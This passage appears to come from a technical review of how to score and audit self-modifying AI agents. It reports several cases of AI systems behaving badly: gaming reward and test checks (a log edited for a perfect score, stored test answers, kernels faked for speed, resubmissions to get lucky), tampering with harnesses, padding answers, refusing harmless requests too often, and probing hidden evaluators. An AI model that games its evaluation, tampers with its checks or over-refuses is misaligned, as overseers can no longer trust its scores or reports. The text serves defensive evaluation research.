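where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term matters more than it may seem to. With α = 0, an agent that writes nonsense and reports zero confidence gets the maximum of 1 every time, whereas an honest agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 averages 0.79. With α = 2, the nonsense agent still gets 1 but the honest one gets 2.19. Training with α = 2 raised the share of questions the smaller model would answer at deployment from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose too.

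A self-modification loop could use the same arrangement, with the evaluator applying the threshold outside the agent's code. Another option is to reward abstaining less on easy questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, lowers the basic reward for abstaining as the model's estimated chance of answering correctly rises, and also penalises abstaining too often.

### True statements that don't help

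In a long answer, an agent can leave out whatever it is unsure of, or replace it with true statements about something else. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into both problems at Meta. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 synthetic questions, using an automatic claim checker with web search. If the checker finds T claims and F have support, the reward is

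R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ.

The first term measures precision and the second measures detail. J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge for the last column.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
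| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When the model was rewarded for precision alone, its answers became more accurate but less useful. Adding a reward for detail made them even less useful, because the model padded its answers with general facts. In an early run, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the judge to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points but made the answers better overall than the original model's.

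The expected loss of detail did appear when Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers instead of using reinforcement learning. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. The "+1" in the reward formula may have prevented this in the reinforcement learning runs, because an answer with a single true claim scores only 1/2 for precision, while one with 30 claims, all true, scores 30/31.

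These results are good evidence that a factuality score needs a companion measure, and that counting true statements isn't enough. Their main weakness is that language models did all the checking and judging, with no human validation.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also raise its safety score by refusing too often. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) examined models trained on harmful prompts paired with refusals. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. According to the paper, the model treats the two kinds of prompt as similar, so learning to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other. The paper's correction trains the model to tell them apart.

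The usual measure of over-refusal is the false rejection rate, the share of harmless requests that an agent refuses. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists several sets of safe prompts that look risky for measuring this rate, including XSTest and OR-Bench. It points out that these sets test each prompt separately, so they can miss an agent that accepts a request but refuses a paraphrase of it.

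A simple combined score is

resisted harmful prompts (%) − refused harmless prompts (%).

An agent that refuses everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, and one that never refuses scores 0 − 0 = 0. An agent that refuses 40% of requests at random also scores 40 − 40 = 0. An agent with refusal rates of 90% and 20% scores 90 − 20 = 70.

The harmless prompts in a usefulness test have to resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that adding ordinary harmless examples to safety training still left strong over-refusal, while adding examples matched to the cues that set off refusals gave a much better balance between safety and usefulness. A usefulness test made of ordinary requests would probably miss over-refusal too, because those requests lack the cues. An agent could pass it and still refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer process.

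A model can refuse less often without becoming less safe. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewarded a small model both for exploring potentially harmful lines of reasoning and for ending with a safe answer. The model refused fewer ambiguous requests, with no reported loss of safety.

Some agent benchmarks make the opposite mistake and give no credit for abstaining. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), current graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. An agent that rewrites itself to raise such a score gains nothing by abstaining instead of leaking the card. The score needs at least three levels, with safe completion at the top, a justified stop below it, and harm far below both.

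### Does theory explain the neglect?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that optimised agents will always neglect what an evaluator doesn't measure. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, and the evaluator measures only K of them. Effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and no effort produces no quality. People give quality i the weight wᵢ, but the agent acts as though the weights were

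γrᵢ + (1 − γ)wᵢ for measured qualities, and (1 − γ)wᵢ for unmeasured ones.

Here rᵢ is the evaluator's weight, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the score drives the agent's behaviour. Four of the axioms are that quality has several dimensions, the evaluator covers only some of them, the agent responds to the score, and effort is limited. Wang and Huang prove from these axioms and the weights above that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than it would in the ideal allocation, and normally puts in less.

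Suppose people value two qualities equally, the evaluator measures one, and γ is 0.8. With wᵢ = rᵢ = 1, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.2. If quality is the square root of effort, the best allocation of effort is proportional to the squared weights, 1 to 0.04, so the unmeasured quality gets about 4% of the effort instead of half.

This is a reasonable explanation of why an agent underinvests in an unmeasured quality, but it doesn't show that the quality will fall. The proof compares the agent with an ideal one, not with its earlier version. As Wang and Huang acknowledge, an unmeasured quality can rise if the agent has more effort to spend or if work on a measured quality also improves it. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent gives unmeasured qualities less relative weight. The paper reports no experiments.

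The model also fits silent agents poorly. In the model, zero effort earns zero on every quality, but a silent agent makes no effort and gets a perfect score for avoiding false claims. The model therefore fits an agent that works hard on the wrong things better than one that stops working.

Wang and Huang use a fifth axiom, that the number of qualities grows as an agent gains tools, to argue that hacking grows without bound. They assume that distortion increases as the measured share of qualities shrinks, but their first result doesn't establish this, and the example above contradicts it. With 100 unmeasured qualities instead of one, each gets about 81% of its ideal effort, up from 8%. All of their proven results concern a fixed evaluator, and they offer only conjectures about agents that can degrade the evaluator.

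### Testing a metric with agents that do nothing

A designer can find most of these faults by scoring a few deliberately useless agents before the real agent starts rewriting itself. Benchmarks have failed this test in several ways.

- **Doing nothing is often correct.** τ-bench tests customer-service agents partly by checking the final state of a database. In some of its airline tasks, the agent should refuse a refund, so the database shouldn't change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returned immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. A later check in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run satisfied 5 of 115 retail tasks.
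- **Abstaining is always correct.** *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses a stress test of 100 questions that the model should always decline, so a silent agent would score 100%. A separate set with answerable questions exposed the cost, as two models needlessly declined 10% of them.
- **The scoring code ignores its own checks.** *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter and stopped without writing the summary. The harness marked the empty submission invalid, then gave it a perfect score.
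- **The judge accepts a fixed text.** *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) got an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from a program that gave the same irrelevant response to every prompt. The judges are now old, but the test is still worth running on new ones.

The designer should run at least three dummy agents through the complete evaluator: one that stops immediately, one that politely refuses every request, and one that returns the same plausible text each time. Their scores should be compared with those of the agent the loop will start from and a cautious agent that people have found useful. If a dummy ranks near the top, the designer should reject the metric.

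It is also a warning sign if the dummy beats the starting agent, even if it ranks below the cautious one. In the example with 100 questions, the penalty rule correctly places the cautious agent B above the dummy C, but C still beats the starting agent A, so a loop starting from A may settle on silence first. The designer can begin with a better-calibrated agent, require a minimum share of answers, or lower the penalty if the real stakes allow it.

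To test whether a metric rewards partial silence, which the dummies can't show, the designer can delete a random 20% of an agent's answers and score it again. Random deletion can't make an agent more discerning, so the score should fall. Agent B keeps 36 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so its score under the penalty rule drops from 30 to 24. Agent A's score rises from −20 to −16, which shows that almost any edit that makes A answer less will look like an improvement.

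These tests take little compute, because most dummies need no language model. The faults they find can take more work to fix. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) rescales each score s as (s − b)/(a − b), where b is the score for uninformative answers and a is the score for perfect ones. On the airline tasks, an agent with 50% would get (50 − 38)/(100 − 38), or 19%. Rescaling removes the credit that uninformative answers earn and makes averages across tasks fairer, but it doesn't change the order of two versions on the same benchmark. The designer has to change the tasks or the scoring to change which versions survive. For example, the designer could pair each refund request that the agent should refuse with a near-identical one that it should grant.

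### Weights or minimums

The simplest way to combine safety and usefulness in one metric is a weighted sum, but the result can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose one agent scores 90 for safety and 80 for usefulness, while another refuses everything and scores 100 for safety and 0 for usefulness. With equal weights, the first agent wins 85 to 50. If safety has 90% of the weight, the refusing agent wins 90 to 89.

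Weights also determine how much good output makes up for bad output. In the reward used by Chen and colleagues, when an answer grows from 20 true and 5 false claims to 40 true and 15 false, its precision term falls from 0.77 to 0.71. With λ = 0.1, the extra detail adds about 0.07 and the longer answer scores higher, but with λ = 0.01 it adds only 0.007 and the shorter one scores higher. A designer can work through a few such pairs with the people who will use the agent and choose weights that match their preferences.

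Some scores give little or no credit for safety without usefulness, or the reverse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training reward that is zero for truly unsafe content, however helpful, and low for unhelpful content, however safe. Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores has this effect, so the refusing agent above gets 100 × 0 = 0. The reward also counts safe alternatives as helpful, so the model can earn credit when it has to decline part of a request. The hallucination score in the Darwin Gödel Machine was weaker because it awarded points for tool use separately, so an agent that never called a tool would still have received half marks.

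A threshold is easier to explain than either formula. The loop might accept only versions at least as useful as the starting agent, then rank those by safety, so that extra safety can't make up for lost usefulness. For severe harms, the designer should also set a minimum for safety, because a few disasters may barely change an average.

Minimums work badly when the measurement is noisy. Suppose the starting agent completes 80% of tasks and the test has 60 tasks. If the minimum is 80%, an equally useful version will fail almost half the time by chance. Lowering the minimum to 75% cuts that failure rate to about one in eight, but a version whose true rate has fallen to 70% will then pass about a quarter of the time. A loop that tries many versions will let some of these through, though staged testing helps here too. Versions may also drift down to the minimum, since usefulness above it doesn't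 improve the score. Using usefulness to break near-ties in safety would discourage that.

No published experiment seems to compare minimums with weighted sums in a self-modification loop. Because a weighted sum lets a gain on one score offset a loss on another, minimums are better for anything the designer isn't willing to trade away, and a weighted sum is better for the rest. Either way, the loop needs a second set of tasks and often a second LLM judge, which has its own weaknesses.

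A minimum usefulness score protects only the abilities its tasks measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used AI systems to develop fixes for ten alignment failures and checked that the fixed models kept their abilities in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. According to the paper, the fixes may have harmed other abilities. For a coding agent, the usefulness tasks should be jobs its users give it, including some long ones that an overcautious agent would abandon halfway.

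## Whether hiding or holding out the evaluator helps

After choosing a metric, a designer decides how much of the evaluator to hide from the agent. Developers use "hidden" for at least four precautions that prevent different failures.

| What the agent lacks | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring code | Edits tailored to the exact rule, such as a filter that deletes the text a detector looks for | Edits that break the detector's input |
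| The test cases | Stored answers and code that recognises particular tests | Tricks that work on any case, such as vague claims |
| Its scores | Trying many variants and keeping whichever scores best | The loop still selects on the scores |
| Write access to the evaluator | Edited tests, deleted records and altered grades | Gaming an evaluator that works as written |

The Darwin Gödel Machine hid its scoring code, but node 114 still got a perfect score by changing the log that the code read. SpecBench hid some of its test cases, which exposed the C compiler that had stored its answers to the visible tests.

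In a self-modification loop, hiding the evaluator's code is the weakest of these precautions, because selection can favour an edit that disables a detector the agent has never seen.

An agent that sees its scores can also work out a concealed rule. If a detector penalises one of 16 phrases, the agent can identify it in four attempts by deleting half of the remaining candidates each time and checking whether its score improves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that agents seemed motivated to learn how they were scored, although the incident it investigated was not a self-modification run.

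Withholding scores would stop this kind of probing, but the loop needs them to choose between versions. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the system can access the scores.

### Private grades in AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that has two nested loops and withholds its selection scores from the agents it tests.

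In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code for a task, such as training a model, and tries to improve it until a fixed budget runs out. The agent sees a public score for each attempt and finally submits one solution. The evaluator then scores this solution on private data. If agent a submits solution xₜ for task t, its grade is

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_private(xₜ),

the average private score over T tasks.

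In the outer loop, a second agent read the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrote the code of the best one. The rewrite replaced that version only if it got a higher grade. The language models stayed fixed, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one. The outer agent's harness was Weco's production research agent, which people had spent two years developing. That agent also served as the baseline.

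Over eight days, the loop produced 100 versions, including the one it started with. It accepted seven rewrites, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. In another test, version 47 took over the outer role and did about as well as the human-built agent, with average best grades of 0.780 and 0.782 after three runs of 50 steps each.

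The rise in the grade doesn't prove an improvement, because the loop used the same grades to choose which rewrites to keep. The seven rewrites added 0.075 in total, or about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so the loop may have accepted some rewrites by luck. To check whether the gains were real, they tested two of the discovered versions on four benchmarks that the run hadn't used.

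| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest optimisation) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research codebases) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

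The final version beat the starting agent on all four tests, which is good evidence that the loop found real improvements. Its advantage over the human-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench. On FML-Bench, that advantage is well within the standard error of about one point. WeatherBench 2 provides little evidence because it has only one task, which each agent attempted three times. The two rewrites that the loop accepted after version 47 clearly helped only on ALE-Bench.

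### Did the private grades reduce reward hacking?

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, a type of task that the loop hadn't used. They tested 38 pairs, each with a kernel and a program that trains a neural network using it. The agents saw only how fast the kernel ran in isolation. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but, inside the training program, either crashed or lost over half of that speedup.

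The rate was 55% (21 pairs) for the starting agent, 39% (15 pairs) for version 47 and 32% (12 pairs) for version 85, compared with 39% (15 pairs) for the human-built agent.

Private grading is a plausible explanation for the fall. An agent that overfits its public score should do worse on private data, so selection on private grades should favour agents that produce sounder solutions. But Srikanth and colleagues did not run the same loop with selection on public scores, so we can't tell from their experiment whether private grading caused the fall.

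The rejected rewrites offer the closest thing to a comparison between selecting on public and private scores. About a quarter of those graded beat the best version so far on public scores but not on private ones. A loop that selected on public scores might have accepted them. But two noisy measurements of the same quality often disagree, so these rewrites may not have overfitted.

The fall in hacking could also have a simpler cause, a reminder that version 85 adds to every prompt for writing code. It tells the model that private data will determine its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Researchers could test this by deleting the reminder and repeating the kernel experiment, which would take much less compute than another full run of the loop. Another new mechanism, a penalty meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, probably contributed nothing,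 because it never changed the agent's choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the benchmark runs.

The sample is also small. If the pairs were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 would be about two standard errors. But the pairs come from only three types of training program, so the uncertainty is larger. The gap of three pairs between the final version and the human-built agent could easily be chance.

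An agent that left every kernel unchanged would have a hacking rate of 0%, so the rate is informative only alongside the speedups the agent achieved. As in the earlier KernelBench study, the rate may also count some honest work as hacking.

Weco AI built both the loop and the human-built baseline, and it took the design of the kernel test from its earlier work on SpecBench. An independent replication would therefore be valuable, ideally with the missing control.

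The grades were hidden only from the inner agents. The outer agent, which writes the new versions, sees every grade and can examine the files an evaluation leaves behind, so it could tailor a rewrite to the selection tasks. Hiding the grades from the inner agents could not have prevented such overfitting, but the results on the four external benchmarks are evidence that it was not serious.

### A patch to the scoring script

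One of the accepted changes affected the evaluation itself. The private scoring script for one task crashed on all test cases whenever a single case failed, so a solution that got nine out of ten cases right could lose credit for all of them. Version 85 included a small patch that stopped one failed case from crashing the others.

Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but it could also raise the agent's grade, so it isn't evidence of restraint. If an agent can change how a private scoring script handles a failed case, it may also be able to make the script ignore the failure. The agent therefore had some influence over the evaluator, even though the inner agents never saw the private scores.

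The patch also complicates comparisons between versions. If it raised the grade on that task, part of the improvement from 0.703 to 0.778 came from fairer scoring rather than better research. When a loop exposes a fault like this, the designer should fix it in the evaluator and regrade the earlier versions, including the starting agent.

### How selection leaks a held-out set

Suppose a loop produces 100 versions of an agent, each with a true pass rate of 70%, and tests them all on the same 19 unseen cases, the most in any of Wahi's legal-compliance suites. On average, the best version will score about 93%. In roughly one loop out of nine, at least one version will pass all 19. With 1,000 cases, the best version will score about 74% on average.

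The agents in this example have seen neither the cases nor their scores, so hiding both does nothing to prevent this kind of luck.

For k equally good versions with a true pass rate of p, each tested on n cases, the best score exceeds p by at most about

√(2p(1 − p) ln k / n)

when n is large. Quadrupling the number of cases halves this figure, while going from 100 versions to 10,000 raises it by only about 40%. A larger test set is therefore a better protection than a shorter run.

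This calculation treats the versions as fixed in advance. In a real loop, each new version builds on versions that scored well earlier, so small chance effects can accumulate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how large the effect can become. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen at random with 50/50 odds, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

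A simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training set and the held-out set. The analyst combined them into a classifier, which appeared to be over 63% accurate when tested on the same held-out set. Each attribute had agreed with the held-out labels slightly more often than chance, and combining hundreds of these coincidences overstated the classifier's accuracy by 13 points. A self-editing loop could inflate a harness's score in a similar way by keeping many small edits, each for a slight gain on the same held-out tasks.

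### Releasing less information

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which limits how much an analyst can learn from each test. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, could work like this in a self-modification loop:

1. A program outside the agent's reach scores the new version on both the visible cases and the held-out ones.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the program returns the visible score. The loop learns only that the two roughly agree.
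3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, prevented overfitting in the experiment with random labels. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes were really related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

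The mathematical guarantee assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the score is an average of values between 0 and 1, and that the analyst has no other access to the held-out set. Under these conditions, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of cases.

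However, the guarantee requires far too many cases for an agent benchmark. By the constants in the theorem, a developer who wants to check 100 versions with a budget of ten, and to be 95% confident that every answer is within 5 points of the truth, needs about 55 million cases. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and their own experiment used 10,000 held-out examples and looser settings, which the guarantee does not cover.

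Thresholdout also needs the visible and held-out scores to agree most of the time. On SpecBench, they often differed by much more than 4 points because the hidden tests combined features that the visible ones checked separately. A loop with tests like these could use up Thresholdout's budget within a few versions. The method is better suited to visible and held-out sets split at random from one pool of cases.

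*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit repeatedly and a leaderboard shows their best score. Let R be the best error rate published so far and η a fixed margin. If a new submission's error rate is below R − η, the method rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new R. Otherwise, it repeats the old R.

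With η = 0.05, the published error can fall only about 20 times on its way from 1 to 0, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the test cases. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n cases. If the organiser instead publishes every score, as is usual, the leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to √k.

A self-modification loop could use the same rule to decide when to replace its best version. If AIDE² had required a gain of more than 0.02, it could have accepted at most three rewrites on the way from 0.703 to 0.778. It would have built on fewer versions that scored well by chance, but it might have discarded some real improvements too small to pass.

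The Ladder's guarantee also assumes independent cases. If the organiser keeps a separate best score for each participant, it assumes too that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A loop that keeps an archive of agents could have the same problem if it kept a separate best score for each branch, so it should keep a single best score for the whole archive. Even then, the Ladder is better suited to a loop that always builds on its best version than to one like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also needs the scores of weaker versions to choose parents.

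As with isolating the evaluator, neither method repairs incomplete tests or wrong labels.

### A final set used once

The easiest way to get an unbiased estimate is to set aside some cases and use them only after the loop has chosen its final version. In the example with 100 equally good versions, the winner that scored 93% on 19 cases would average 70% on a fresh set.

A final set can also be much smaller than one that must stay accurate under repeated use. The table gives the number of independent cases needed to guarantee an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence.

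| What the developer tests | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One finished version | 185 |
| 100 versions fixed in advance | 415 |
| 100 versions in a loop, using the Ladder with η = 0.05 | about 40,000 |

The first two figures come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, and the last from Blum and Hardt's theorem. All three are worst-case guarantees, and repeated testing often does less harm in practice. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a real competition on the website Kaggle, they found there had been little overfitting to prevent, and their leaderboard did not differ significantly from Kaggle's.

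Kaggle splits its test data into two parts, using one for the public leaderboard during the competition and the other for the final ranking. A developer running a self-modification loop can do the same, as long as they don't reuse the final set. If they change the loop after a disappointing result and try again, the final set has started to influence selection and they need a new one.

A single test of the final version can miss rare failures. If its test cases resemble those the loop used to select versions, it also can't show whether the improvement extends to other situations.

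### Testing on a different benchmark

The most useful evidence on this last problem comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. In this study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to correct a particular failure in a smaller model, such as hallucination or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The agents did not rewrite themselves, but they faced the same selection problem as a self-modifying agent because they submitted one method after another and saw each one's score.

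A separate evaluator tested each trained model on three to five benchmarks for the chosen failure. On each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, gives c = 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these values, so large gains on two benchmarks could not make up for neglecting a third. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 would score 0.20, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary average. If any value was zero or negative, the overall score was zero.

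The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities, but it could miss substantial losses because it couldn't reliably distinguish a drop from noise until a score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and saw their scores, but not the test cases. The researchers kept one benchmark per failure completely secret from the agents. They stored its data under a separate user account, whose files the agents had no permission to read. They used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then ran a final test with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result.

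These unseen evaluations largely confirmed the gains. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods chosen for the final test did better than the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison. The evidence is stronger for hallucination, where the secret benchmark was a different dataset, than for power seeking, where it consisted of other games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised for. Anthropic made both the agents and the models that ran the Petri audits, so the two may share some blind spots.

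The study also tested what happens when agents optimise only one benchmark. For prompt injection, where a model obeys an instruction planted in the data it is reading, the winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on the benchmark it was optimised for, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, three teams each optimised a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods changed the average score on the other two by no more than 0.03.

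Keeping the test cases unseen did not prevent this failure. The agents had never read an example from the benchmark, but selection still favoured methods that suited its format and scenarios. Testing on more cases from the same benchmark would probably not have revealed the problem. This is a good reason for a self-modification loop to select on several benchmarks and check the winner on a different kind of benchmark.

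Refusal also scored well in the jailbreak runs. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, methods that the evaluator rejected for refusing too many harmless requests achieved 95.2% of the possible improvement, compared with 43.1% for accepted methods. The rejected methods would also have scored well on an unseen set of harmful prompts.

In the main runs, which used several benchmarks, further optimisation helped less and less on the final test. For two failures, the researchers ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. A lower score is safer.

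| Failure | Untrained model | Method near the middle | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The researchers caution that four methods for each of two failures can't show whether the benefits level off. For instance, the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. Still, a developer could save money by checking a few mid-ranking versions on an unseen test before paying for more turns of the loop.

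The researchers could use Petri to confirm these results because they hadn't used it for selection. In a separate experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri itself as the score. The best of more than 50 attempts reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is promising, but 65% is probably somewhat too high because it is the highest of many scores on the test the agents were optimising.

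Some agents in the main runs tried to exploit this kind of luck. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 submissions, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three. An evaluator can remove the incentive by recognising identical submissions and recording their average score instead of the highest.

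## Checking the run for tampering

Once a loop is running, a developer can look for tampering in the code changes, the records of each run, and suspiciously high scores. Code changes are worth reading even when the scores look normal. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno poisoned the benchmark tasks given to HyperAgents. The system then added a permanent instruction for its agents to skip checking whether a website's security certificate is genuine. A score based on solved tasks probably wouldn't reveal this, but a reviewer could see it in the new instructions.

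### Classifying suspect edits

In their study of harness tampering, Wang and colleagues classify each suspect edit by the functional role in which it causes a failure and by which of seven obligations it violates. The roles are the five introduced earlier: execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation.

| Obligation | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
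| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its required procedure |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and data keep their required contents |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item is linked to the right run, version and source |
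| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing |

In Wang and colleagues' main example, a long and mostly harmless change includes two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. They class this as a failure of representational fidelity in recording. The evaluation computed the right number, so a developer should look for the fault in the code that stores the score.

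The definitions don't depend on the agent's intent, so honest mistakes count too. An agent that shortens its logs to save space might violate completeness without trying to mislead anyone, so "tampering" is too strong a word for many of the findings.

### Testing auditors with planted edits

Real harness changes don't come with verified labels, so to test auditors, Wang and colleagues took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, add one to five pairs of edits to each. One edit in each pair violates an obligation, while the other is a harmless edit in the same place with the same apparent purpose. Because Sol wrote both, an auditor can't succeed just by recognising Sol's style.

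In the classification test, the auditor judges specific lines. In the localization test, it has to find the bad lines in the whole change, as it would in a real loop. The table shows some of the results and the estimated cost of one localization run.

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Bad edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
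| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Luna is good value because it costs about a thirtieth as much as Sol and finds most of the planted edits. Wang and colleagues suggest the trained Qwen model for a first screening, but it flags harmless edits almost as often as bad ones, so it would save a reviewer little work.

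The auditors were worse at explaining bad edits than at finding them. Luna named the correct functional role for 40.2% of all bad edits, counting missed edits as errors, or about 54% of the edits it found. The breakdown of real findings by role relies on these labels, so its figures are rough, including the 59% of HyperAgents findings that concerned evaluation.

### How common was tampering in real runs?

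Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit published runs. It reported at least one finding in 63.1% of Darwin Gödel Machine iterations and 73.6% of HyperAgents iterations. The rate was 84.6% for ADAS, which searches for new agent designs written as code, and 18.3% for AFlow.

These rates depend heavily on how many edits an iteration contains. Luna's false-positive rate of 6.3% is per planted harmless edit, so an iteration with many harmless edits gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. With m harmless edits and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

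1 − 0.937^m.

Luna also misses a quarter of bad edits, which lowers the reported rate. The next table shows estimates of the true rate after correcting for both errors, assuming that every affected iteration contains exactly one bad edit.

| Harmless edits per iteration | Chance of a false alarm in a clean iteration | True rate, Darwin Gödel Machine | True rate, HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 81% | 96% |
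| 5 | 28% | 65% | 85% |
| 10 | 48% | 39% | 66% |
| 15 | 62% | 3% | 40% |

Wang and colleagues say that real changes often contain many edits across several files, so the lower rows can't be ruled out.

However, the AFlow result suggests that the lower rows are too pessimistic. At a false-alarm rate of 6.3% per edit, four harmless edits would trigger false alarms in 23% of clean iterations, more than AFlow's total rate. Either AFlow's changes are very small, or Luna flags ordinary edits less often than the planted harmless ones. The second is plausible because those planted edits were designed to resemble tampering.

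Wang and colleagues also inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, but the paper doesn't give the results and refers readers to its supplementary material. If reviewers labelled 100 randomly chosen findings and published the results, readers could estimate the share that are real to within about 10 percentage points. Without such a check, the audit is good evidence that suspect edits occur in several systems, but weak evidence of how often they occur.

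The same uncertainty affects the average number of findings in the final best agents, which was 3.5 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 for HyperAgents. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 1.18 findings per iteration, so an agent with only three typical changes in its ancestry would have about 3.5 findings even if tampering had no effect on selection. To show that selection favours these edits, a study would have to compare winning lineages with losing ones of the same length.

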